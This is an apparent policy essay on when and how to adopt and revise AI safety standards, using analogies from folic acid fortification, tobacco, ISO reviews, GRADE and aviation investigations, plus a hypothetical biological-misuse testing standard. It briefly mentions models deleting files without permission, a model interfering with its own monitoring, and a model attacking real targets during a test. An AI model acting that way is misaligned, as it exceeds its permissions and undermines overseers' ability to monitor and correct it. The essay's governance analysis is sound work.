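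Some of the harms people fear from AI could not be undone. Bad dietary advice can also kill people, but researchers can learn from those deaths and give better advice to the next generation. A large enough AI catastrophe might leave no such opportunity. This makes it more dangerous to have a falsely reassuring standard, or to have no standard at all. It could also lengthen the revision lag, because strong evidence against a weak safeguard might not arrive until it was too late.

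The best reason to expect quicker corrections in AI is that researchers can repeat many tests in days, whereas the Women's Health Initiative followed its participants for about eight years. An AI developer can run identical copies of a model that differ only in whether they have a safeguard, and can always keep a comparison group without it. If a safeguard cut the share of tasks in which a model deletes files without permission from 2 percent to 1 percent, then by a standard calculation about 2,300 runs in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

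This advantage shrinks when the failure is rare. If the safeguard instead halved a failure that happens once in 200,000 tasks, the developer would need more than nine million runs in each group. Adding computers also doesn't speed up studies of what people can do with a model's help, such as the eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

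## When to standardize on thin evidence and when to wait

Most of the cases so far concern guidance that came too early, but officials can also wait too long. Folic acid is the clearest dietary example.

### Folic acid in flour

Folic acid is a synthetic form of vitamin B9. A woman who has too little of the vitamin early in pregnancy is more likely to have a baby with a neural tube defect, in which the brain or spine does not form properly. These defects include spina bifida, which can paralyse the legs, and anencephaly, which is fatal. The neural tube closes about four weeks after conception, often before a woman knows she is pregnant, so tablets mainly help women who start taking them before they conceive. In one large survey in England, only about a third of women had done so. Flour fortified with folic acid reaches almost everyone who eats bread.

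In the early 1980s, the evidence that vitamins prevent birth defects was thin. Richard Smithells and colleagues had found fewer defects among women who took multivitamins, but these women were also better off, which lowered their risk anyway. A randomized trial in Cardiff had only 111 women, with two affected pregnancies in the folic acid group and four in the placebo group.

Nicholas Wald then proposed a much larger trial. Wald (2022) recalls in *Folic acid and neural tube defects* that some critics thought the trial useless because vitamins could not possibly work, while others thought it unnecessary because a possible benefit was enough to settle policy. Britain's Medical Research Council withheld funding for a time. If officials had recommended multivitamins without the trial, researchers might never have learned which vitamin mattered.

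The trial went ahead with British funding, according to *Failures in reproductive health policy*, and reported in 1991. Among women who had already had an affected pregnancy, 4 milligrams of folic acid a day reduced the rate of defects by 71 percent, and the other vitamins had no apparent effect. In 1996 the United States ordered millers to add folic acid to cereal products, and the requirement was fully in force by 1998. In Britain an advisory committee recommended fortifying flour in 2000, but the government did not announce that it would until September 2021, according to its *Summary of responses and government response*. The British requirement covers non-wholemeal wheat flour and starts on 13 December 2026, according to the official guidance *Bread and flour labelling and composition*. That is 28 years after the American requirement was fully in force and 35 years after the trial reported.

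Morris, Addor and colleagues (2021), in *Prevention of Neural Tube Defects in Europe*, estimated the harm from this delay with a formula from earlier research:

share of defects remaining = (new blood folate ÷ old blood folate)^−0.81

British women had a median of 16.2 nanomoles of folate per litre of blood, and fortification at the American level would have added about 4.26. The formula then predicts about 17 percent fewer defects. Morris and colleagues estimated that fortification would have prevented between 2,508 and 3,344 affected pregnancies in the UK from 1998 to 2017. The lower figure assumes that a quarter of women were taking tablets at the right time and would have gained nothing from fortified flour.

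This estimate comes from a model, and the data on blood folate were patchy. But it fits what happened in the United States, where the rate of spina bifida and anencephaly fell by about a quarter after fortification, from 0.76 to 0.56 per 1,000 births. Food Standards Scotland's *Bread and flour to be fortified with folic acid* gives the UK's own forecast, which is similar to the estimate, at around 200 cases prevented a year.

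Some caution was reasonable at first. The trial used about 20 times the daily dose that American flour provides and enrolled only women at high risk. Officials also worried that extra folic acid could hide a deficiency of vitamin B12, which can damage the nerves. Wald replies that doctors can now test for B12 directly, and that no country has stopped fortifying. By the mid-2000s, results from the United States, Canada and Chile had largely resolved the doubts about dose, so most of the British delay came after the evidence was good. Folic acid therefore clearly shows the harm of adopting a proven practice slowly, but it offers weaker support for adopting an unproven one.

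### Tobacco and fossil fuels

In debates about AI, people who want early rules more often cite tobacco. Researchers had robust evidence in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on the packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes how tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while publicly stressing the uncertainty. It describes a similar pattern in the oil industry. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, but in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

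In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI could delay protection. They quote three calls for more evidence without attribution and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to a California AI bill.

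The quotations sound alike, but people who are right that evidence is weak use the same words as people who are stalling. Robert Olson used similar words when he asked the Senate for more research on dietary fat, and his request was reasonable.

Tobacco is also a poor example of acting on thin evidence. The studies of smokers were observational, like many studies of saturated fat, but lung cancer was many times more common among smokers, a gap that is hard to explain by other differences between the groups. Nobody has evidence that strong for an AI safeguard.

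The comparison works better as an argument for disclosure. Tobacco and oil companies knew things about their products that the public did not, and AI companies are in a similar position. *The California Report* stresses that it is not suggesting AI companies have the same motives. Hiscott (2025) notes in *Smokescreen* that some leaders of AI companies also differ in publicly emphasising the dangers of what they are building. She offers the cynical explanation that they may hope regulators will rely on them for guidance.

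### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues want governments to introduce process rules for AI before writing detailed safety requirements. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, while substantive rules limit what developers may do with their AI systems. In food law, a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule, and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules quickly, because these can supply the missing information.

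"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 policy goals for gathering evidence about AI risks, such as registering frontier models with a government, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of them and the United States met one. The paper also gives a good reason not to expect the evidence to appear without such policies, which is that lawyers warn companies against writing about dangers in internal documents that a plaintiff could use in court. Unless the law requires a company to record its risks, the company may be legally safer if it doesn't look at them closely.

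Many of the people Casper and colleagues criticize now favour similar first steps. The article they single out, published by 17 researchers in 2024, argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before they pursue "highly committal policy". Its first author, Rishi Bommasani, then became a lead writer of *The California Report*, which calls for policy that both uses and generates evidence. The report recommends public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much proof a government needs before it goes further.

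American states have begun to pass such rules, including California's SB 53. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which from 2028 will require frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* explains that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply the California and New York approach nationally.

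Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", which seems right. Some of their other goals have larger downsides. One would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, which could make the industry's untested practices the legal standard of adequate care. Even standardizing a reporting form can be premature. If the form has no category for a model that interferes with its own monitoring, regulators could collect data for years without learning how often this happens.

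### Early drafts or more investigation

Holden Karnofsky, who has long worked on AI risk, thinks companies should develop safety practices the way they develop products, by releasing an early version and improving it. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he expects that mature risk management could take decades, as it has in other industries. Some of the evidence may not exist until the dangerous systems do. A company that waits for rigorous methods will therefore probably have no safety practices in the meantime, and using imperfect ones may be the fastest way to learn. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

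He does not think governments can work this way as easily. A company can replace its policy whenever it likes, but every change to a law means a new political fight, perhaps with a different majority. He suggests governments require companies to publish their safety practices without prescribing the details, or set up institutes that can advise but not enforce.

Karnofsky would judge a company partly by how often it revises its framework. Anthropic would do very well by that measure, although some of its revisions weakened its promises. He would also look at whether a company lists its open questions and eventually resolves them, which is harder to do without learning something.

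Almost two years later, Ajeya Cotra of METR found that the field still lacked what it needed to discuss standards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is about the risk that people lose control of AI. She argues that researchers have no shared understanding of how large this risk is, what companies are doing about it or how well that works. Companies' claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

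Publication would also help the companies. Cotra explains that competitors find it very difficult, socially and legally, to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. These documents are rarely detailed enough for another company to repeat the work. As a result, three years of iterating on safety frameworks, as Karnofsky recommended, have produced less shared knowledge than he might have hoped.

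Cotra's argument is a reason not to expect too much from audits. An auditor in Illinois may confirm that a company kept its promises without finding out whether keeping them reduces risk. Still, she thinks the world will probably need shared technical standards for controlling AI, enforced across the industry and internationally.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argued in a September 2026 essay that no laboratory had solved the core problems of aligning and monitoring AI. According to Forkast, he called for voluntary slowdowns and for mandatory safety thresholds that outside auditors would enforce. If he is right that these problems are unsolved, regulators or anyone else setting the thresholds will have to guess where to set them, though a guess may be better than nothing if the danger is close.

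Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former head of mission alignment, blames the safety community for not having usable standards ready. This seems only partly fair. Researchers outside the companies could have drafted more standards, but without access to the companies' private models and records, they could not have tested those drafts properly.

### The objection from competition

Some people oppose new standards mainly because of their effect on the market. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to keep the existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Lofgren and her colleagues feared that California's 2024 bill would harm American competitiveness. David Sacks and Aidan Gomez have made related complaints about computing thresholds and the proposed industry standards body. *The California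 Report* also warns against burdensome requirements that favour established companies.

This objection is strongest when compliance has a high fixed cost. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in sales, but 20 percent from one with $5 million. If the audit turned out to be useless, the state could repeal the requirement, but that would not bring back the small companies that had closed, including any with a safer way to build AI.

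Legislators can avoid much of this harm by exempting small companies, as Illinois did. Waiting for evidence of marginal risk is a weaker reason to reject reporting rules, because researchers need information from the companies to measure that risk.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model can make these disagreements more precise. It is only illustrative, and all the numbers in it are invented.

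Suppose that a safety practice is sound with probability *p*. Each year it is in use, it brings a benefit *B* if it is sound and does harm *H* if it isn't. Decisive evidence will arrive in *T* years, and officials will need another *L* years (the revision lag) to withdraw a bad practice. If they wait for the evidence, they adopt the practice after *T* years only if it has proved sound.

Acting now gains *T* years of benefit if the practice is sound, and costs *T* + *L* years of harm if it is not. On average, adopting it now is better than waiting when

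*pBT* > (1 − *p*)*H*(*T* + *L*)

Suppose officials are 60 percent confident that a practice is good, and that it would do one unit of benefit a year if good and one unit of harm a year if bad. Suppose also that they will need five years to learn which it is. The expected benefit over those years is 0.6 × 5 = 3. The expected harm is 0.4 × (5 + *L*), where *L* is the number of years they would take to withdraw a bad practice, and it reaches 3 when *L* is 2.5. Officials should therefore adopt the practice early only if they could withdraw it within two and a half years of learning that it was bad. If they were only 50 percent confident in it, they would at best break even, and only by withdrawing it immediately.

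The result changes a lot if adoption affects how quickly the evidence arrives. In this example, the practice is worth adopting early only if officials would drop a bad version within 7.5 years of adopting it, including both the wait for evidence and the revision lag.

| Change to the example | Years to decisive evidence after early adoption | Longest acceptable revision lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 years |
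| Everyone adopts the practice, so researchers lose their comparison group | 8 | None, because adopting early is always worse |
| The rule makes companies publish useful data | 2 | 5.5 years |
| A bad practice does only a quarter as much harm | 5 | 25 years |
| Officials who wait would take five more years to adopt a proven practice | 5 | 10 years |

The row on lower harm supports the case for process rules, since a useless reporting duty mostly wastes staff time. The last row reflects what happened with folic acid in Britain, where officials took decades to act after the proof arrived. The basic model assumes they would act immediately. A government that is slow to adopt good practices has more reason to start early, though that reason is weaker if it is equally slow to drop bad ones.

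The same formula can roughly estimate how confident the American Heart Association should have been in its cholesterol limit in 1968. Hu's study of eggs appeared 31 years later, and the federal limit lasted another 16 years. If the benefit of a correct limit equalled the harm of a wrong one, and Hu's study counts as decisive, adopting the limit early made sense only for someone at least 60 percent sure that it was sound. The people who chose the limit did not know how long it would last, and they probably thought a wrong one would do little harm.

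### When a harm cannot be undone

In the basic model, a bad practice does no further harm once officials withdraw it. Irreversible harm continues, so it needs a separate term. Suppose that waiting adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that a sound practice would have prevented, and that the catastrophe would be as bad as losing 10,000 years of the practice's ordinary benefit. The expected loss from waiting rises by 10 years of that benefit. The left side of the formula becomes 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 9, and officials could accept a revision lag of up to 17.5 years.

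This is the best argument for acting on thin evidence about AI, but it also applies to bad standards. Suppose instead that an unsound practice creates the same one-in-1,000 chance, because companies that pass a meaningless test stop looking for the danger. If this is the only risk, the right side becomes 0.4 × (15 + *L*), which is at least 6, so adopting the practice early is never worthwhile. If both risks exist, the longest acceptable lag is 7.5 years.

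The possibility of catastrophe makes it more important to know whether a weak standard would add some protection or replace a better precaution, but it does not settle when to act. Requiring companies to keep their existing safeguards while they try a new one is safer in this respect than letting a test result excuse them from all other precautions.

### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the argument depends on how much harm delay would cause. Pachocki and many others in the field think the harm could be enormous and could come soon, while Casado thinks the case still rests largely on hypotheticals. More data on current models would only partly resolve this disagreement, because the worst predictions concern models that do not exist yet. If decisive evidence is very far away, the revision lag hardly matters in the formula, and the decision depends on *p*, *B* and *H*, which people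 find hardest to agree on.

People also disagree about whether early rules will generate evidence. Casper and colleagues expect them to, but whether they do depends on the rule. When the United States added folic acid to flour and Britain did not, the difference helped researchers see what fortification achieved. Britain's peanut advice made it harder for researchers to see what the advice achieved. An AI rule is more likely to produce evidence if companies must record outcomes that outsiders can examine, and if some developers continue to use other methods.

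Karnofsky's proposal depends most on whether anyone will revise the early versions. He is fairly confident that companies can, and much less confident about governments. The record supports him on speed, but in the model, quick revision helps only if officials or companies use it to remove practices that don't work.

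## Review mechanisms for AI safety standards

The people who write a standard can plan for being wrong by scheduling a review, monitoring new studies continually, setting an expiry date, or naming an event that would reopen the text. Standards bodies, health agencies and regulators outside AI have tried all of these, with uneven results.

### Scheduled review

ISO, the international standards organisation, has for decades reviewed each of its standards at least every five years. If the responsible committee does nothing, staff automatically send out a ballot, according to the OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*, an account that ISO supplied. The ballot asks national standards bodies whether people in their country use the standard and whether it is technically sound. So few replied that in 2016 ISO made voting compulsory for countries that take part in the committee. National bodies can still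 vote carelessly, and ISO concedes that their answers may be wrong when they consult too few people. Nobody has to test whether the standard achieves its purpose, so a committee could easily confirm a weak AI test that many companies use.

ISO (2026) told its committees that "stability dates" will replace this five-year review from May 2027. Under the new ISO/IEC Directives, the rules ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission, a committee must review a new standard within five years. It can then confirm the text for up to 12 years at a time, with no limit on the number of confirmations. Committees may also revise a standard at any time, and an AI committee might well choose shorter periods. But a busy committee could confirm a standard at its first review and not review it again until 17 years after publication.

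European standards have a similar timetable. CEN's *Review of European Standards* provides for a review after five years, or earlier if the European Commission or a member asks for one. The first scheduled review of EN 18286, the quality management standard under the AI Act, is therefore due in 2031. CEN does not review European standards that are identical to ISO ones. If ISO confirms its version, the European version stays in place too.

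Experience with medical guidelines suggests that five years between reviews is too long for a field where research moves quickly. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, Paul Shekelle and colleagues examined 17 guidelines from a US health agency and judged that seven needed an update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid. They reached no conclusion on the last. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* reports their estimate that 90 percent of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years but half were out of date after 5.8. Interpolating between those figures, about a third would be out of date after five years. The sample was small and came from one agency, but Shekelle's group recommended reassessing guidelines every three years, and many medical handbooks now advise the same.

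Organisations often miss review deadlines. *Updated recommendations* looked at nine updated guidelines from NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, and found a median of 7.2 years between versions. Even a review that happens on time can leave a standard unchanged, as the US cholesterol limit showed.

Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, pointed out that a fixed review date wastes effort in a field that changes slowly and comes too late in one that changes quickly. An AI safety standard can have both problems, because its record-keeping rules might be good for ten years while its test questions might be useless within one.

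### Living guidelines

A living guideline avoids this problem because its editors can update one recommendation without revising the rest. They also search for new studies, often every month, according to *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, an evaluation of Australian stroke guidelines.

The COVID-19 pandemic was the first large trial of living guidelines. The World Health Organization kept one on drug treatments, summarizing randomized trials as they came out. In November 2020 it advised against giving the antiviral remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trial results, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness at high risk of needing hospital care. *Living methods for living guidelines* (White, Turner and colleagues, 2024) reports that editors in Australia searched for studies daily and issued more than 130 updates in three years.

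The most detailed record comes from NICE, whose staff searched for evidence weekly and checked ongoing trials monthly. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer et al., 2024) tracked 1,182 NICE recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022. NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update or withdraw a recommendation after something prompted a change. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, but the median drug recommendation lasted only 335.

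About 91 percent of the recommendations rested on the committee's consensus, without a cited study. These lasted a median of 739 days, compared with 321 for recommendations based on quantitative evidence. The consensus recommendations may have lasted longer because nobody was running studies that could have contradicted them, not because they were better. Much AI safety guidance is in the same position, so a committee that searched every week for evidence on it might find nothing useful most weeks.

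Living guidelines also take a lot of work. One group monitored 20 cancer guidelines for a year and found 80 pieces of new evidence, of which only 19 contributed to a change in the advice. Frequent changes are harder for a company to follow than for a doctor, who can simply prescribe a different drug, because the company can't repeat an audit every month. For AI, living guidelines probably suit test questions and technical instructions better than legal duties.

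### Grading the evidence and the advice separately

Many medical bodies use a system called GRADE, which can make an early recommendation less misleading. A panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. The panel then lowers the rating if, for example, the studies were badly run, had too few participants, disagreed with one another or measured something only indirectly related to the question.

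The panel decides separately how strongly to recommend the practice. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a strong recommendation implies that almost all well-informed people would choose the treatment. A weak or "conditional" one implies that most would but some would reasonably refuse. More than 110 organisations have endorsed the system.

A standards body could use the two ratings, strength of recommendation and certainty of evidence, to tell companies to adopt a practice for now without claiming that it works. If the American Heart Association had been able to rate its 300-milligram cholesterol limit "conditional recommendation, very low certainty" in 1968, later committees might have looked harder for a reason to keep it. Food labels and school menus could still have left out the ratings, so any rule that copied the number would have to include them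 too.

GRADE generally discourages strong recommendations when certainty in the evidence is low, but allows them in five situations. One is when a treatment might help with a life-threatening condition. For blastomycosis, a severe fungal infection, a panel strongly recommended one of two drugs on weak evidence because it may save more lives, even though it is known to be more toxic. A panel can also strongly advise against a practice that has uncertain benefits and might do catastrophic harm.

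Experts often make strong recommendations outside these exceptions. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined heart and cancer guidelines from US medical societies, including the American Heart Association. Of the 354 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence, 288 (81 percent) fitted none of the five situations. The problem was more common when the panel had relied on consensus. The societies use their own grading systems, so they had not broken their own rules.

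In another set of national guidelines, reviewers could afterwards fit about 70 percent of the strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence into one of the situations that allow them, although none of the guidelines had cited those situations. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* reports that the reviewers most often chose the life-threatening situation. An AI committee could use that exception for almost anything, since nearly every frontier safety practice is meant to prevent a catastrophe. The committee should at least have to name the exception, explain how the practice might help and estimate what it will cost.

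### Sunset clauses

Formal standards rarely expire, but ISO and IEC have one type that does, the Publicly Available Specification. A committee can issue one when there is an urgent need, with a simple majority instead of the two-thirds required for a full international standard. Within six years the committee must convert it into another kind of document, or ISO/IEC withdraw it automatically. This seems a good fit for a young AI practice, although six years is a long time in AI and a committee could convert the text without learning much about the practice.

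A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless its supporters get it renewed, so critics don't have to organise a repeal. But legislators can renew a law out of habit, or let it lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because lawmakers could not agree on terms. An AI safety rule could lapse in the same way during a dangerous period, so drafters need to decide in advance what will apply if nobody acts in time.

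### Planned adaptation in US regulation

A review or expiry date achieves little if no new evidence is available by then. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that had committed in advance to reconsider a rule and also made a systematic effort to gather evidence for the review. They identified 32 candidates, mostly in health, safety and the environment, but only five met both criteria.

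Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule. The researchers found their candidates partly by asking lawyers and officials for suggestions, so five out of 32 is not a reliable rate for US regulation as a whole. Still, strikingly little came of several presidents' orders that agencies review their old rules.

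The five successes covered air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Air pollution is the most developed case. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to review its limits on six pollutants every five years. It has often been late and began several reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, the reviews changed how the agency measures soot and dust. It first counted all airborne particles, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those smaller than 2.5, because research had linked the smaller particles most strongly to illness. Congress paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews.

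The particle rules are an encouraging example for AI because the EPA replaced a poor surrogate measure with a better one. If a review of an AI standard only changed the passing score on a bad test, it would accomplish much less.

In each of the five programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. People outside the agencies also imposed the arrangement. Agencies rarely volunteer for it, and McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons: punishing a company for breaking a rule that may soon disappear is awkward, changing course looks weak, and most of the budget goes on new rules. Companies often value stability more than the chance to reopen old rules, and campaigners may fear losing what they have won.

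Legislators who want reviews of AI standards should require them by law and fund them. Even well-established programmes depend on funding. The US panel that sets recommended vitamin intakes used to update them about every five years, but after its core funding ended in 1995, it had to find sponsors for each review.

### Reviews triggered by events

Aviation regulators can revise safety rules after an accident without waiting for a scheduled review. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every US civil aviation accident, and recommends changes when it finds a cause that the rules did not address. It has made well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80 percent. This shows that they take the board seriously, but it does not measure how many lives each change saved. The board also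 studies near misses, so it can find some problems before anyone dies.

Near misses matter even more for AI, because a rule that reopens a safety standard only after a catastrophe has failed in its main purpose. An event like the July 2026 incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, in which a model attacked real targets during a test, could trigger a review. But AI incidents can be harder to detect than plane crashes, since someone who gets a chatbot's help with a weapon may leave no evidence that a regulator can see. Review triggers for AI therefore depend on requiring companies to report what they find.

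A trigger also needs a clear definition and someone independent to decide whether the event that should prompt a review has happened. The EU's rule on updating its computing threshold has neither. But a trigger can be too precise. If a standard requires a review after any incident with more than $10 million in damage, it doesn't require one after a $9 million incident that exposed a much worse danger.

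### Separating reviewers from rule-makers

The National Transportation Safety Board was part of the Department of Transportation until 1975. Congress made the board independent after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting its recommendations. The regulator's staff can still help with an investigation but cannot join the discussion of what caused the accident, because the cause may be a design their agency approved.

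The EPA separates its scientists from its policy officials in a similar way. Its research staff summarise the studies on a pollutant, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to change the limit. The officials can weigh cost and politics, but they have less chance to adjust the science to suit the decision they want.

Separating reviewers from decision-makers does not stop the decision-makers from ignoring them, as the US departments did with much of their dietary committee's advice in 2026. A law could require decision-makers to list each finding they reject and explain why. Reviewers also need protection from whoever pays them or gives them access. The National Academies, which took part in four of the five programmes, don't let sponsors choose panel members or approve draft reports. By contrast, Anthropic had the right to veto one of METR's reviews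 of its risk report.

### Citing a dated version or the latest one

When lawmakers cite a standard in a law, they have to decide whether the law will follow later revisions. A dated reference cites one edition, such as the 2026 version, and a later edition has no legal effect until officials change the citation. An undated reference automatically follows the latest edition.

Suppose a standards committee takes three years to replace a faulty test, the new limit for most ISO projects before any extension, and lawmakers then need another 18 months to update a dated reference to it. The law would require companies to use the faulty test for four and a half years after the committee began work, including 18 months after the committee had replaced it. With an undated reference, the requirement would last three years.

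An undated reference is faster, but it lets an unelected committee change what the law requires. If a few AI companies dominate the committee, they could weaken their own legal duties without a public vote. US law on school meals uses a kind of undated reference, so the goals for school meals changed when the departments diverged from their expert committee's advice in 2026.

The European Commission cites harmonised standards by edition. As a compromise, a new edition could take effect after a set period, such as six months, unless the regulator objects and publishes its reasons. This would usually save time without giving up public control, but only if the regulator had enough technical staff to notice a weakened test in that time.

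### A worked example: testing for biological misuse

Drug regulators have considered a form of approval that combines several of these mechanisms. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes "adaptive licensing", in which a regulator conditionally approves a drug earlier than usual for a limited group of patients. Researchers then follow those patients through registries and health records, and the regulator adjusts the licence as results come in. A standard for AI models could work similarly.

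The standard below and its numbers are hypothetical. It requires a developer to test a frontier model for biological misuse before release. A model that scores above a cutoff on practical virology questions needs strict safeguards, such as filters and strong security. A standards committee drafts the text, an independent panel reviews the evidence, and a regulator makes the final decision.

| Part of the standard | Example |
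|---|---|
| Stated assumption | A model that scores below the cutoff gives novices little more help in the laboratory than the internet does |
| Evidence grade | Very low certainty, with a strong recommendation to run the test and a conditional one to use this cutoff |
| Result that would refute it | In a randomized trial, novices with a model below the cutoff finish the central laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with only the internet, by more than chance would explain |
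| Data duty | Developers give the panel their scores, methods and reports of attempted misuse, and help pay for a shared trial |
| Review trigger | The refuting result, a confirmed case of serious misuse, or near-perfect scores by models from three developers |
| Expiry date | Two years after adoption |
| Interim rule if it lapses | Testing and reporting continue for a year, but a low score no longer exempts a model from strict safeguards |
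| Protection against weakening | Any looser version needs a published review by the panel and 60 days' notice, and does not apply to models already in testing |

The certainty is very low because nobody has compared how much models with different scores help people in a laboratory. The 2025 trial with novices was too imprecise to rule out a doubling of their success, and the models it tested are now old. The strong recommendation to run the test relies on GRADE's exception for life-threatening situations, and it is easier to justify because the burden of testing is small compared with the possible harm. That argument doesn't apply to the cutoff, so a developer could propose a different one if it explained why and reported its model's score on the common questions, which would give researchers scores to compare.

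Evidence against the cutoff may never be found unless someone can pay for the research. In the 2025 trial, 6.6 percent of the internet group finished the central tasks. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The total is more than four times the number who took part in 2025, so the developers would share the cost. The panel should choose the researchers, so that no developer can pick a team likely to clear its model. It should also decide in advance what results would show that the cutoff is too strict, such as a large trial in which models well above it made no useful difference.

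The duty to provide data has to cover failed and repeated attempts as well as final scores, because a model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. The panel could publish the scores and methods but keep the test questions private, since the questions could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. After release, developers would report attempts at misuse that they detect, much as doctors report side effects of drugs. McCray and colleagues warn that the American system for reporting side effects was weak, partly because it relied on busy doctors to suspect that treatments they had chosen were doing harm. AI developers have a similar reason not to look for misuse of their own models, so the regulator would need the power to inspect their records.

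Near-perfect scores are a trigger because a test that every leading model passes can no longer be used to compare them. Once a trigger occurs, the panel might have 60 days to report, and the committee another 90 to propose a change or explain why none is needed. NICE made its COVID-19 updates much faster, but companies would need time to prepare for a new test.

Two years is probably about the shortest expiry period that leaves time to gather evidence. Recruiting people for the shared trial might take six months, and running it and analysing the results might take another year, which would leave six months for a decision. A longer period would give companies more certainty, but by the end of it the models tested in the trial might be several generations old.

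The interim rule is meant to stop anyone from gaining much by letting the standard lapse. If a lapse ended all the duties at once, a company that disliked them could escape them by delaying the renewal. Under the interim rule, companies would lose the benefit of a low score during a lapse, so they would have a reason to help finish the revision. People who want stricter rules might then prefer to stall, which is one reason to limit the interim period to a year. After that, the remaining duties would end unless legislators renewed them. Companies might still try to wait out the year, and no default removes every incentive to delay.

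The ban on applying looser rules to models already in testing would prevent last-minute changes such as the one Anthropic made to its security requirements in May 2025. The regulator could tighten rules more quickly. In an emergency, it could impose a stricter rule immediately, but the rule would lapse after six months unless the panel found evidence to support it.

Making a standard harder to loosen also makes it harder to remove a requirement that turns out to be useless. The panel should therefore be able to recommend dropping a requirement, and the committee should have to answer within the same 90 days. The regulator might also want to loosen the standard because foreign competitors face weaker rules. That can be a legitimate reason, but the regulator should have to state it openly and leave the evidence grade unchanged, since a competitor's decision to release a model is not evidence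 of whether the test works.
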